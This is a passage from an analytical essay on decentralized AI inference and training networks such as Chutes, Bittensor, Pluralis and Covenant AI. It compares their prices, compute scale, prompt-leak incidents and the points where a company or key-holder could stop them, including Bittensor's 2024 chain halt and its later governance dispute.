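The figures don't necessarily conflict, because customers can also go to Chutes directly. Chutes' finances provide a rough check on them. TAO Daily's *Full Recap of Chutes’ NS* reports that Chutes earned over $1.3 million in 90 days early in 2026, or about $14,400 a day. Agar's *From Volume to Value* (2026) reports that Chutes processed about 9.8 million tokens per dollar of revenue at the start of February, which implies roughly 140 billion tokens a day. Agar, who works at Chutes, also writes that volume then fell by 45% in six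 weeks, which would leave fewer than 80 billion. The claim of 160 billion was therefore plausible for the winter but probably well out of date by April.

All of this is small by industry standards. Javed reports that AkashML processed 1.7 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter in early 2026. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter alone processed about 25 trillion a day in November 2026.

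### Whether it is cheaper

In April 2026, Chutes was considerably cheaper than Together.ai, a conventional provider of open-weight models. The table shows Own Your Mind's comparison, in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Model | Chutes | Together.ai |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $0.27 / $1.00 | $0.60 / $1.70 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.38 / $1.72 | $0.50 / $2.80 |
| Mistral Small 24B | $0.03 / $0.11 | $0.10 / $0.30 |

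Prices on Chutes can change quickly. OpenRouter's *Chutes* listed DeepSeek V3.2 at $0.28 for input and $0.42 for output in June 2026, but Chutes' own price list showed $1.00 for each in the autumn. GLM-5.1 became slightly cheaper over the same period.

The discounts depended heavily on Bittensor's subsidy. Own Your Mind valued the new TAO going to the subnet at about $60 million a year, more than 20 times an outside estimate of its customer revenue. The ratio is still about 11 with Chutes' own, higher revenue figure.

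Income per GPU also shows the gap. Agar reports that revenue per GPU rose from $4.05 to $5.89 in six weeks. These must be daily figures, because dividing Chutes' daily revenue by $5.89 gives about 1,800 GPUs, which fits other reports of its size. After the increase, each GPU earned about 25 cents an hour from customers. Chutes charges $2.25 an hour to rent out an RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper card than the H200s in its fleet, so no miner would supply H200s for 25 cents an hour without the tokens.

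Own Your Mind also cites an estimate that Chutes would have to charge about $1.41 per million tokens to cover its costs without the subsidy, compared with $0.88 at Together.ai for a model with 70 billion weights. The estimate may be too high, because it seems to count the whole subsidy as a cost, when some of it is presumably profit for miners and validators. Dividing the $60 million annual subsidy by a year's output, at about 117 billion tokens a day, gives the same price.

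Chutes (2026) reported in July that its revenue had risen to 34 cents per million tokens, from about 14 cents in March. The increase came partly from giving up unprofitable customers, so it doesn't show that scattered GPUs are cheaper to run than a company's own.

### Free tiers, price changes and missing models

Many of the unprofitable customers had paid nothing. For almost a year, Chutes had given some early users 200 free requests a day. It ended their access to models on trusted hardware on 27 February, the day it announced the change, and the rest of the free quota on 15 March (*Community Announcement*, 2026). Agar puts the cost of the free quota at about $6 per user per month, for around 11,000 users. A separate free service on OpenRouter, which another company had sponsored and which had accounted for about 20 billion tokens a day, ended at about the same time.

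Chutes also tightened the limits for paying customers and moved several of its best models out of the cheapest plan. Some companies had been running their businesses on $20 monthly subscriptions, and a single account could use up to $6,400 worth of computing. By the autumn, Chutes had stopped selling monthly plans.

None of this has much to do with decentralization. Any startup that sells below cost may have to withdraw its offers, and a flat monthly price attracts heavy users whoever owns the GPUs. The 2026 GPU shortage also affected conventional providers.

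TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* reported that Chutes was moving entirely to trusted hardware. The team expected some instability, and models that couldn't run on such hardware would disappear. Chutes would lose these models because it uses strangers' machines and needs to hide prompts from their owners, which a company that owns its servers doesn't need to do.

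It can also be hard to know whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Own Your Mind searched for a registered company behind Rayon Labs and found none, and it identifies one of the founders only by a pseudonym. Anonymous miners are normal on a permissionless network, but customers can reasonably want to know whom they are paying.

Customers also have to trust that they are getting the model they paid for, as they do with any provider. The endpoint tests that Karvonen and colleagues describe work equally well on conventional companies. The signed statements from Chutes' trusted hardware could in principle provide stronger evidence, but in August 2026, Khan (2026) wrote in *Last Week in Chutes* that checks anyone could run independently were a work in progress.

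### Who reads the prompts

The best recent evidence on confidentiality comes from a study of the wider inference industry, not only decentralized networks. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos planted secrets in about two million prompts and sent them to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon account. If anyone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

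*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three providers showed signs of a breach they hadn't known about. In one case, someone had taken every test request sent during a few short periods and was trying some of the keys they contained within hours. In the other two, the stolen requests included some that the researchers had marked for "zero data retention", which means the provider shouldn't routinely store them. This setting doesn't protect against an attacker who can read requests as they arrive.

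Open supply also put customers' prompts at risk. On one marketplace, which Dragos didn't name, each request went to the reseller with the lowest price. A reseller could keep the customers' prompts by switching on logging, without breaking into anything. The resellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections who were trying the stolen logins one at a time. Critics of scattered inference worry about this kind of abuse, because a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest stranger, with nothing to stop them reading it, will eventually choose someone who does.

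But professional providers also leaked or misused data. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. Together is the conventional provider that Own Your Mind used for its price comparison, and OpenRouter's report links to a Together notice about prompts that leaked in June and July 2026. The AI developer MiniMax admitted that its security system had extracted web addresses from customers' requests and opened some of them.

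Trusted hardware helps only if the provider sets it up properly. One of the providers OpenRouter removed was apparently Phala, which sells only inference on trusted hardware. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

In November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside the protected area at NEAR AI, another provider of this kind. The protected area seals a program off from the machine's owner, but it doesn't fix security holes in the program itself. The software had a control route with no password, and a second bug let outside requests reach it. Outside reviewers had noticed the missing password in August but hadn't spotted the rest of the attack path.

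These failures are a concern for Chutes because it depends on similar hardware in machines it doesn't own, but they aren't evidence that Chutes has leaked anything.

### Professional data centres behind one address

TAO Daily reports that about 50 miners supply Chutes with thousands of GPU instances. These include H200s and B200s, which few people have at home, so Chutes is very different from the popular picture of these networks as thousands of gaming PCs. Customers reach all the GPUs through one team's website and address, which raises the question of what is decentralized about Chutes.

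Ownership of the GPUs behind Chutes is somewhat decentralized. There are around 50 owners, although a few may supply most of the GPUs. Admission is also more open than at an ordinary company, since Chutes describes its miners as "anonymous and permissionless". But taking orders, billing and choosing a miner are all centralized, so customers use Chutes as they would an ordinary inference company. In April 2026 the code for the platform, miners and validators was private.

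Hyperbolic has even less claim to be called decentralized. Its suppliers are separate companies, but they would be separate without Hyperbolic too, and buying from many suppliers isn't enough to make a business decentralized. OpenRouter also sends its customers' requests to many independent providers, and people generally call it a router or an aggregator.

A more useful test is whether a stranger can supply computing power without a company's approval and a customer can buy it without going through that company.

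| Service | Main hardware | Can a stranger supply it? | Can a customer bypass the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash rentals | Data-centre servers | Yes | Yes, by placing an order on the blockchain |
| AkashML | GPUs on Akash | Yes, through Akash | Not for the endpoint, but they can rent a GPU and run the model themselves |
| Chutes | Data-centre GPUs from about 50 miners | Yes, with suitable hardware | No |
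| Darkbloom | Privately owned Macs | Yes, with a Mac that passes its checks | No |
| Hyperbolic | About 30 GPU clouds | Probably not | Not through Hyperbolic, but they can approach the clouds directly |

Who controls the sale matters more than where the GPUs are. Akash passes both parts of the test even though most of its machines are in data centres, while Darkbloom passes only the first despite using the most scattered hardware of the five.

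The team behind Chutes seems to agree that one company isn't enough. Khan calls Chutes.ai "one service provider on the network" and outlines a plan for others, such as one in the UK and one in Singapore, to sell access to the same GPUs under their local rules. This was still a plan as of August 2026.

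## How far decentralized training lags behind the frontier

Networks like Chutes depend on models that companies trained in their own data centres and released openly. If those companies stopped publishing weights, the networks would have to train replacements themselves. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralized ones, and concluded that decentralized training probably wouldn't catch up this decade.

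### The runs on one scale

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six FLOP per weight per token. For Covenant-72B, that is 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest centralized run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in mid-2026, though other labs may have passed it without disclosing it.

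Two runs from September 2026 can be compared on the same scale. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a model with 13 billion weights that was trained on only 62.4 billion tokens, because the run was a test of new software. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token. Its training on 18 trillion tokens was due to finish on 1 December. Marin is an open research project but is not decentralized, and the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the GPU time.

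| Run | Where | Total FLOP | Times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-13B, 2026 | Internet | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 100,000 |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | Internet | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| Consilience, 2025 | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B, 2025–26 | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Marin 535B, 2026 | Donated GPUs | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 |
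| Grok 4, 2025 | Data centre | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

One gift therefore paid for about five times as much training as Covenant-72B's 70 or more participants managed between them.

Comparing only finished training runs also slightly understates how far the networks lag. According to Epoch AI, final training runs account for only a small fraction of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development. A network that struggles to assemble 20 nodes can't test many training recipes before committing to one, as a company can.

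Epoch AI also put the speed of the largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than Microsoft's Atlanta site. The Templar figure looks roughly ten times too high. In the settings that Lidin and colleagues report, each node processed 11.8 million tokens (30 × 192 × 2,048) in a round of about 21 minutes. With 16.9 nodes contributing on average, that is about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which makes the gap closer to 4,000-fold. At Epoch AI's figure, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days, but Templar Research launched the run on 12 September 2025 and it was still going in late December.

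### The catch-up arithmetic

Epoch AI counted a 600,000-fold increase in the size of decentralized runs since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about 5-fold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year:

years to catch up = log(gap) / log(decentralized growth / frontier growth)

A 1,000-fold gap gives 5.0 years and a 1,700-fold gap gives 5.4, close to Epoch AI's own answer of five and a half.

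The catch-up time is very sensitive to the growth rate. A 600,000-fold increase over five full years would be 14-fold a year, which raises the catch-up time to 6.6 years. At 10-fold a year, catching up takes ten years, and at 5-fold it never happens. Growth is also easier from a tiny base than from a large one. One funded startup with a token was enough to go from a few volunteers' GPUs to 160 B200s, but another thousandfold increase would need roughly 160,000 B200s.

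A bigger problem is that after five years at these rates, both kinds of run would use about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigawatt cluster, about the largest that companies might have by 2030, could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or about a thirtieth of that. So at least one of the trends has to slow before the five years are up.

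Growth in decentralized training seems to have slowed. At 20-fold annual growth, the largest run would be about nine times the size of Covenant-72B nine months after Lidin and colleagues published their report, but nobody seems to have finished a larger one. Frontier growth could also slow. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and that they would reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense.

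Money was part of the reason decentralized training lagged behind the frontier. In March 2026, TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reported that the team thought token prices and the cost of Nvidia B200 GPUs had left participants little room to improve. Covenant AI was preparing another run, but it left Bittensor in April.

### Idle GPUs, Folding@home and Bitcoin

To estimate how large a decentralized network could get, Epoch AI used three yardsticks.

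Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centres had about 300,000 each, under 2% of the total, so even a modest share of idle chips would make a very large network. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

But somebody else may be renting the chips that OpenAI isn't using, and during the 2026 shortage many owners could find paying customers. Companies have also built much larger sites since. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Chinese data centre at 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, four times as many as the largest sites had a year earlier.

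Folding@home is a better guide to what volunteers will do for free. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and 100 days at that speed would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4's training compute. However, Long gives a figure half as high and describes the March 2020 peak as temporary, with normal capacity much lower. The calculation also assumes perfect efficiency, but nodes training one model together become less efficient as their number grows. Many of the volunteers' PCs also couldn't have met Pluralis's minimum requirements, let alone Covenant AI's stricter ones.

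Bitcoin shows how much computing infrastructure people will build when they are paid for it. Epoch AI valued its mining hardware and sites at about $30 billion, by multiplying the network's computing speed by one mining company's cost per unit of speed. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Bitcoin mining machines can't train models, so the comparison is only about investment. It depends on a token that can raise as much money as Bitcoin has. In July 2026, Bittensor was paying miners across all its subnets about $151 million a year. At that rate, it would take about two centuries to pay out $30 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

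Epoch AI used Folding@home and Bitcoin to estimate that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and train with 50 to 5,000 times as much computing power. It concluded that the current fast growth might last another three to six years. That timeline is too long for the current rate of 20-fold a year, at which a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Spreading the same increases over three to six years means growing about 4-fold a year, which is slower than the frontier. By Epoch AI's own estimates, then, the networks would reach their growth limits well before catching up with the frontier.

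Bandwidth probably won't keep decentralized training runs from growing. Epoch AI calculates that INTELLECT-1 could have been eight times as large over the same connections if its nodes had sent 4-bit updates with only a quarter of the values. Since larger models also need more data, training it would have taken about 64 times as much computing, or roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B has already achieved part of that increase.

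### Old models and cheaper ones

A thousandfold gap in computing doesn't mean an equally large gap in ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

This also works against the networks. Llama 3.1 8B is an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, with a ninth as many weights as Covenant-72B. The table compares Meta's published scores for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with the scores of Covenant-72B's chat version. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam questions.

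| | Covenant-72B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, chat |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.9 | 48.3 |
| GSM8K | 63.9 | 84.5 |
| MATH | 26.3 | 51.9 |

The two developers prompted their models differently, so the MMLU scores are effectively equal, but the differences in mathematics are too large to dismiss. Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens using 7 × 10²³ FLOP, only 1.5 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. Most of the difference probably comes from better data and more thorough fine-tuning. Lidin and colleagues also blame data and training recipes, not the network, for the tests on which their model trails older centralized ones. They fine-tuned it only on examples without step-by-step reasoning, which is unlikely to have helped its mathematics scores.

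If that's right, a decentralized project could improve a lot without adding GPUs. But Covenant-72B is still, according to *ImportAI 449*, the kind of model that people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024. Open-weight models from data centres are much closer to the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best of them at cyber tasks, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

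Falling training costs make any fixed level of ability easier to reach, even for a network that never catches up with the frontier. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level to a third each year, a network that never grew could train a model as good as Grok 4 after about 6.3 years, when the computing needed would have fallen about 1,000-fold (3^6.3). If the network also grew 4-fold a year, it would need only 2.8 years. This is roughly why Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralized models to trail very far behind, despite its pessimism about their size.

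The threefold figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that labs publish their better methods or that others rediscover them. Cheaper training also helps everyone else, and a university that can afford to train a model of a given ability on its own has less need to pool hardware with strangers.

### Who would pay for a larger network

Long, who runs Pluralis, thinks sceptics put too much weight on cost. In his view, users flock to the best model, so a more expensive way of training pays for itself if it produces a better model. He expects decentralized training to produce the best models eventually, because it can use far more hardware than any company owns. Scattered machines don't need a data centre's cooling, and they can use cheap power from sources too small or remote for a large site, such as landfill gas. It matters little if a contributor's GPU sits idle half the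 time, as long as the whole network is fast.

His main evidence for the scale is Bitcoin, which used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, or about 70 times the power of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. The comparison is weaker now, because companies may have 10-gigawatt clusters by 2030.

Other enthusiasts emphasize access more than size. Lidin and colleagues hope that open participation will become the normal way to train large models, so that people without a huge cluster can take part. Prime Intellect presented INTELLECT-1 as a step towards community-trained frontier models, although the company later moved its largest project to a central cluster. Avraham and colleagues argue that sharing a model's income among its contributors could keep paying for new models.

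The strongest claims come from Brukhman (2026), who writes in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that decentralized contributors are already training "frontier-scale models" and closing the gap faster than the United States or China. No run in the table supports the claim about scale. Brukhman founded CoinFund, which has invested in Pluralis.

Sceptics reply that anyone rich enough to train at the frontier has better options. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan shows how a company could spread one run over 23 sites in the eastern United States if no single place had enough power. The sites would be linked by 4,800 kilometres of private fibre carrying 6 million gigabits per second. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. So even a company that had to split a run between sites would have no reason to use the public internet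 or let strangers contribute hardware. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, because extra sites bring more permits, more failures and more complicated software.

Smaller developers don't obviously need strangers' GPUs either. At the speed and participation that Lidin and colleagues report, Covenant-72B took about 380,000 GPU-hours, including nodes whose updates Gauntlet left out. At an assumed $5 an hour for a B200, that's $1.9 million. A company could have trained the model for less on 160 rented GPUs in one building, because nearly a third of the nodes' work never made it into the model. Pluralis raised $7.6 million (Weiss, 2025), enough to do that several times over.

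The optimists' argument therefore depends on finding hardware that costs much less than the market price, because its owners have already paid for it or care about the project. The Pluralis-8B run gives some sign that this is possible. Avraham and colleagues allowed at most 60 outside nodes at a time, and the places filled within two days. They also turned away most data-centre GPUs to show that the system didn't need them, so the run could have been larger. But 60 nodes is a very small sample of the world's idle GPUs, and no one has yet tried to keep 10,000 of them training one model for months.

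## Who can still stop a decentralized network

Even if somebody got 10,000 GPUs to train one model, the run could stop within minutes if they all relied on one company's server. A network that uses many people's hardware can survive the loss of any one machine, but its participants also share other services, from the site where they download the software to the exchange where they sell their tokens. How easily someone could stop the network depends on who controls each of these services and how quickly the participants could replace it.

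### Chips and internet connections

Lidin and colleagues expected Covenant-72B's participants to bring B200 GPUs, which are all made by Nvidia. Nvidia, or a government that restricts its exports, could keep new participants from buying such GPUs. This would limit a network's growth, but GPUs that people already own would keep working. Finding another supplier would take longer than replacing any other layer, because it takes years to design competitive chips and build enough of them.

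Networks that require trusted hardware, such as Chutes, still depend on the chip manufacturer after the sale. If the manufacturer stopped vouching for the keys built into its chips, the GPUs would still run but could fail the network's checks.

An internet provider can disconnect one participant, and a government can order every provider in a country to block a network's known addresses. Participants in a training run can't easily hide what they are doing. Avraham and colleagues calculated that a Pluralis-8B contributor would need, at worst, about 40 megabits per second for activations and gradients alone. At that rate, a node would send over 400 gigabytes a day. Nodes also had to be reachable from outside, so their addresses were not secret. But the network can keep running after losing one home, or even one country, if nodes elsewhere have the same layers or a full copy of the model.

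### Repositories and entry nodes

A new participant needs the network's software, the address of at least one machine already connected, and often a copy of the weights.

Developers often distribute software through PyPI, a public repository for Python packages. PyPI can block a package quickly. A PyPI incident report (2026) describes a malicious version of telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services. Someone reported it 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload, and reports from trusted users triggered an automatic quarantine 1 hour and 57 minutes later.

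PyPI built this system to stop malware, but it could block a package that a decentralized network needs just as quickly. Nodes that already had the software could keep running, and the developers could put the package on their own website the same day. Newcomers would then have to find the new address and decide whether to trust it.

Weights are also easy to move once people have copies. Covenant AI published Covenant-72B's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under a licence that lets anyone redistribute them. If Hugging Face removed them, someone with a copy and a 100-megabit upload connection could put all 145 gigabytes on another site in a little over three hours. A takedown would work much better against a model that few people had downloaded.

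Many networks also have entry nodes, which tell newcomers how to find the other participants. SwarmLLM has a built-in address for this, and the Bengali run needed at least one "backbone" machine online at all times. If the entry nodes go offline, participants who already know each other can usually continue, and any of them can publish a new address. Managing without an entry node is much harder if it also decides who may join.

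### Cloudflare and the validator in the Covenant-72B run

Covenant-72B's participants never had to connect to each other directly. After each round of training, every participant uploaded its compressed update to its own storage space on R2, Cloudflare's file-storage service. Each also shared the location and credentials needed to read the files. The validator read the updates, scored them and published a list of the ones it chose. Everyone then downloaded those from Cloudflare.

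Lidin and colleagues chose this design because uploads were fast, Cloudflare could distribute the files quickly, and the validator could examine updates without anyone writing them to the blockchain. A participant's internet provider would have seen traffic to Cloudflare rather than to dozens of other participants, which made the run harder to block country by country. But the design also meant that one company, Cloudflare, could stop the run.

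Cloudflare could have excluded one participant by closing its account, or stopped the exchange by closing every participant's account. The nodes could have kept training separately for a while, but their copies of the model would have diverged, so in practice they would have had to pause. Lidin and colleagues give no sign that Cloudflare interfered.

A pause wouldn't have destroyed the model, because every participant had a full copy. Other companies sell the same kind of storage, and the updates from one round took up only about 50 gigabytes. Handling the downloads was harder, because about 24 active participants each fetched 17 updates of 2 gigabytes, or roughly 800 gigabytes in total every 21 minutes. A volunteer's home server couldn't have delivered that much, but another large storage company could have. Moving the run would probably have taken a few days, mostly to change the software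 and get everyone to open new accounts.

The validator could also have stopped the run by not publishing its list. Another validator could have replaced it, since the scoring method was public, but would have needed suitable GPUs and enough stake for the participants to get paid. Stake on Bittensor is so concentrated that few people could have stepped in without support from large holders.

### What Pluralis kept for itself

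In the abstract of their paper, Avraham and colleagues present Agora as "permissionless", and they write later that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster. But they also acknowledge that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes." Pluralis kept control of four things that the run needed:

- **Admission.** The Authorizer, a single service, decided who could join and which layers they would get. It could also change the hardware requirements during the run.
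- **Checkpoints.** Pluralis's nodes saved copies of each stage to cloud storage, and new contributors downloaded their starting weights from there.
- **Averaging.** Contributors sent their weights to Pluralis's nodes, which computed the averages and sent them back.
- **The first and last stages.** Only Pluralis's machines held these layers.

The Authorizer gave each node it admitted a signed credential with an expiry date. Nodes checked each other's credentials without contacting the Authorizer each time they exchanged data. If the Authorizer had failed, nodes already in the run could have continued until their credentials expired. Pluralis could remove a node by refusing to renew its credential, and could bar the node's account from returning.

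Losing the averaging nodes would also have done gradual damage. Each worker would have kept its own weights whenever an average failed to arrive, so the copies would have drifted apart. Pluralis didn't let contributors do the averaging because a contributor who left halfway through would have spoiled part of the average for everyone in that stage.

The first and last stages gave Pluralis the most power. Every text had to pass through both, so switching off either would have stopped training at once. Contributors couldn't have restarted the run on their own because they had never held those stages' weights. Covenant-72B's participants each had the whole model, so they could have continued with a new storage company and a new validator. Splitting a model to keep contributors from copying it also makes them more dependent on the company that has the missing parts.

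Pluralis has published Agora's code, so someone else could start a new run without the company. The Authorizer isn't essential if one person runs all the nodes. Avraham and colleagues write that their goal is a protocol with no central orchestration. But none of this would have helped anyone save the model that Pluralis-8B's contributors had already spent weeks training.

### How Bittensor's developers halted the chain

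The clearest example of someone stopping a decentralized AI network is from July 2024, when Bittensor's developers halted its blockchain to stop a theft.

The attack had begun on 22 May, when someone used leaked login details to upload a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI. Manifold, a company that helped respond to the attack, explains in *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) that the fake differed from the real software in a single file, which sent users' decrypted wallet keys to a web address that looked like one belonging to the Opentensor Foundation. The attacker had used the version number 6.12.2 before the foundation could, so the foundation's upload of its own 6.12.2 produced an error. Its staff may have missed the error because a long chain upgrade was under way.

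The attacker waited until 2 July to use the stolen keys. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) quotes the foundation's timeline. The theft began at 7:06 p.m. UTC, and the foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. At 7:41, it put the validators that add blocks to the chain (not the subnet validators that score miners) behind a firewall, so nobody could connect and no transactions could go through. By then the attacker had taken about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million.

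The chain had processed no transactions for about 35 hours when The Block published its article on 4 July. The foundation was still working to restore normal operation the next day, according to ChainCatcher (2024).

The halt probably saved other users' money, but it also showed that one organisation could stop every payment on the network within 15 minutes of noticing a problem. Miners could keep running their GPUs, but without the chain the network couldn't record their scores or pay them.

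The second chokepoint was a bridge, which lets people exchange tokens on one blockchain for equivalent tokens on another, where they may be easier to sell. By 7:27, when Manifold heard about the theft, the attacker had moved 3,000 TAO across the bridge to Ethereum. Manifold and the bridge's operators shut it down four minutes later. The attacker didn't know this and sent another 10,000 TAO, almost a third of everything stolen, which got stuck in the closed bridge.

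PyPI has remained a weak point for Bittensor. StepSecurity analysed a later malicious package that tried to send out data by three different routes.

### The key that can rewrite the rules

Bittensor's developers can also change the chain's rules through a function called sudo. According to Docs.rs' *pallet-sudo 46.0.0*, whoever controls the sudo key can carry out any operation that the software reserves for its highest authority, or pass the key to someone else. On Bittensor, these operations include replacing the chain's software, so the key's holders could change who gets paid or shut out a subnet. They couldn't switch off a miner's GPU or delete a model that people had downloaded.

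Bittensor's *Governance* identifies the holders as the Triumvirate, which has three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation. Any two keys are enough to act. Another page of Bittensor's documentation calls this a "centralized model" that helped the network get started but has to change.

According to Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), the Triumvirate's proposals needed approval from a majority of the Senate, whose members were the largest validators. *Governance* also warned that a thief could have taken over the whole network with a single sudo key. By mid-2026, the developers had removed the Senate from the software and there was no voting on the chain, so two key-holders could act without anyone else's approval.

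Under the planned replacement, up to 20 selected community members could submit proposals, and two of the Triumvirate's three members would have to approve each one within seven days. A group of at most 32 people would then review it. Half would be owners of the subnets with the highest-priced tokens, and half would be large holders of stake.

The reviewers would have 24 hours to respond, or up to two days if many objected. With all 32 seats filled, 17 votes could block a proposal. If too few people voted, the proposal would take effect automatically. The Triumvirate would lose the power to act alone but keep a veto. The second stage would have no effect until the reviewers' seats were filled.

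Bittensor has already missed one date for this change:

- In May 2026, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that the new system would arrive "this summer". (Const is the online name of Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder.)
- On 11 June, Taostats' *Governance* (2026) noted that the code was unfinished and not yet on a developers' test network.
- On 19 June, a draft of Bittensor's *Governance* (2026) announced the system as live from 24 June.
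- On 3 August, Bittensor updated its documentation, which still described the system as undeployed and sudo as the method in use.

The deadline for a full handover is also unclear. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* gives the end of 2026 as the target, while other accounts give December 2027. The entry for the next upgrade in Bittensor's *Releases* doesn't mention a change in governance.

### Covenant AI's charges and Steeves's answers

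Who controls Bittensor became a matter of public dispute on 9 April 2026, when Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the network. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, who had previously worked at the Opentensor Foundation, called the Triumvirate "decentralization theatre" and accused Steeves of keeping effective control over it, according to The Block. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Dare also made four more specific charges, which Steeves answered the next day.

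| Dare's charge | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended new tokens for Covenant AI's subnets | He has no power to do that. He sold some of his alpha, which affected the subnets as anyone's sale would |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power |
| He shut down the team's subnet infrastructure | "Not even sure what this one means" |
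| He used large token sales to put pressure on the team | He sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |
| He controls the Triumvirate | None |

Both men could be largely right about the new tokens. Under the investment-based rule in force that April, any large holder could reduce a subnet's income by selling its alpha, without using the sudo key. Steeves said he sold because the three subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all their miners' pay. His figure of 1% doesn't show how much harm the sales did, because it compares them with his own investment rather than with the size of the subnets' token pools.

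Steeves's claim that he can't suspend payments is also narrower than it sounds. The Triumvirate can change the payment rules, and Bittensor did cut off inactive subnets while the same rule was in force. His control over payments depends on whether he can count on a second signature whenever he wants one.

A website called Tao Papers, which appeared on the day of Dare's announcement, tried to show that he could. *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that the site examined records of 41 network upgrades. BlockEden.xyz (2026) writes that about 93% of changes, which would be 38 of the 41, came from infrastructure one operator controlled, and that the other two signers approved them within minutes.

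This is still an allegation from an anonymous site with an obvious interest in the dispute. Quick signatures don't prove that one person was giving orders, since the three could have agreed in private beforehand. But a private agreement would still have left everyone else no time to object. BlockEden.xyz contrasts this with Ethereum, where several independent teams write the software and public discussion of a change often lasts months.

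### What Covenant AI kept and what it lost

Covenant AI ran three Bittensor subnets: Templar for the kind of training that produced Covenant-72B, Basilica for renting out computing power, and Grail for further training of existing models. After leaving, it kept its staff, its training methods and Covenant-72B's weights, which anyone else could also use and nobody at Bittensor could have taken away.

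BSCN reports that Covenant AI also left with more than $10 million from selling about 37,000 TAO, as much as the whole network creates in ten days. Dare said the team would continue its work elsewhere. IQ.wiki describes a planned market for computing power and a method called PULSE, which sends only the weights that have changed since the last update.

However, Covenant AI lost its subsidy and the ready supply of miners that came with it, so it would need another way to pay people for its next run. The loss is serious because the team's main achievement was persuading strangers to contribute eight B200 GPUs each.

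Other people lost money as well. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, and later to about $262. The three subnets' tokens fell 58% to 68%, according to MyToken. Miners who had kept the tokens they earned and investors who had trusted the team had no warning. FalconX describes a fear that other startups will also use Bittensor's subsidy to get established and then leave.

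The subnets stayed behind, and Index.vn reports that, according to Steeves, miners and possibly some former Covenant AI staff were already organising to keep them going. Within about a week he proposed a system called Conviction, in which owners lock up their tokens for a set period to show that they intend to stay. He said that Dare had worked on the idea before leaving the foundation, and that his own "real error" was not introducing it sooner.

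Conviction would also allow takeovers. Under the plan TAO Daily describes, a challenge becomes possible once a subnet is more than a year old and conviction reaches 10%. This would help subnets survive an owner's departure, but owners would risk losing control to richer rivals. The Triumvirate held the power to turn takeovers on, because doing so required a sudo transaction.

### Temporary controls and the right to fork

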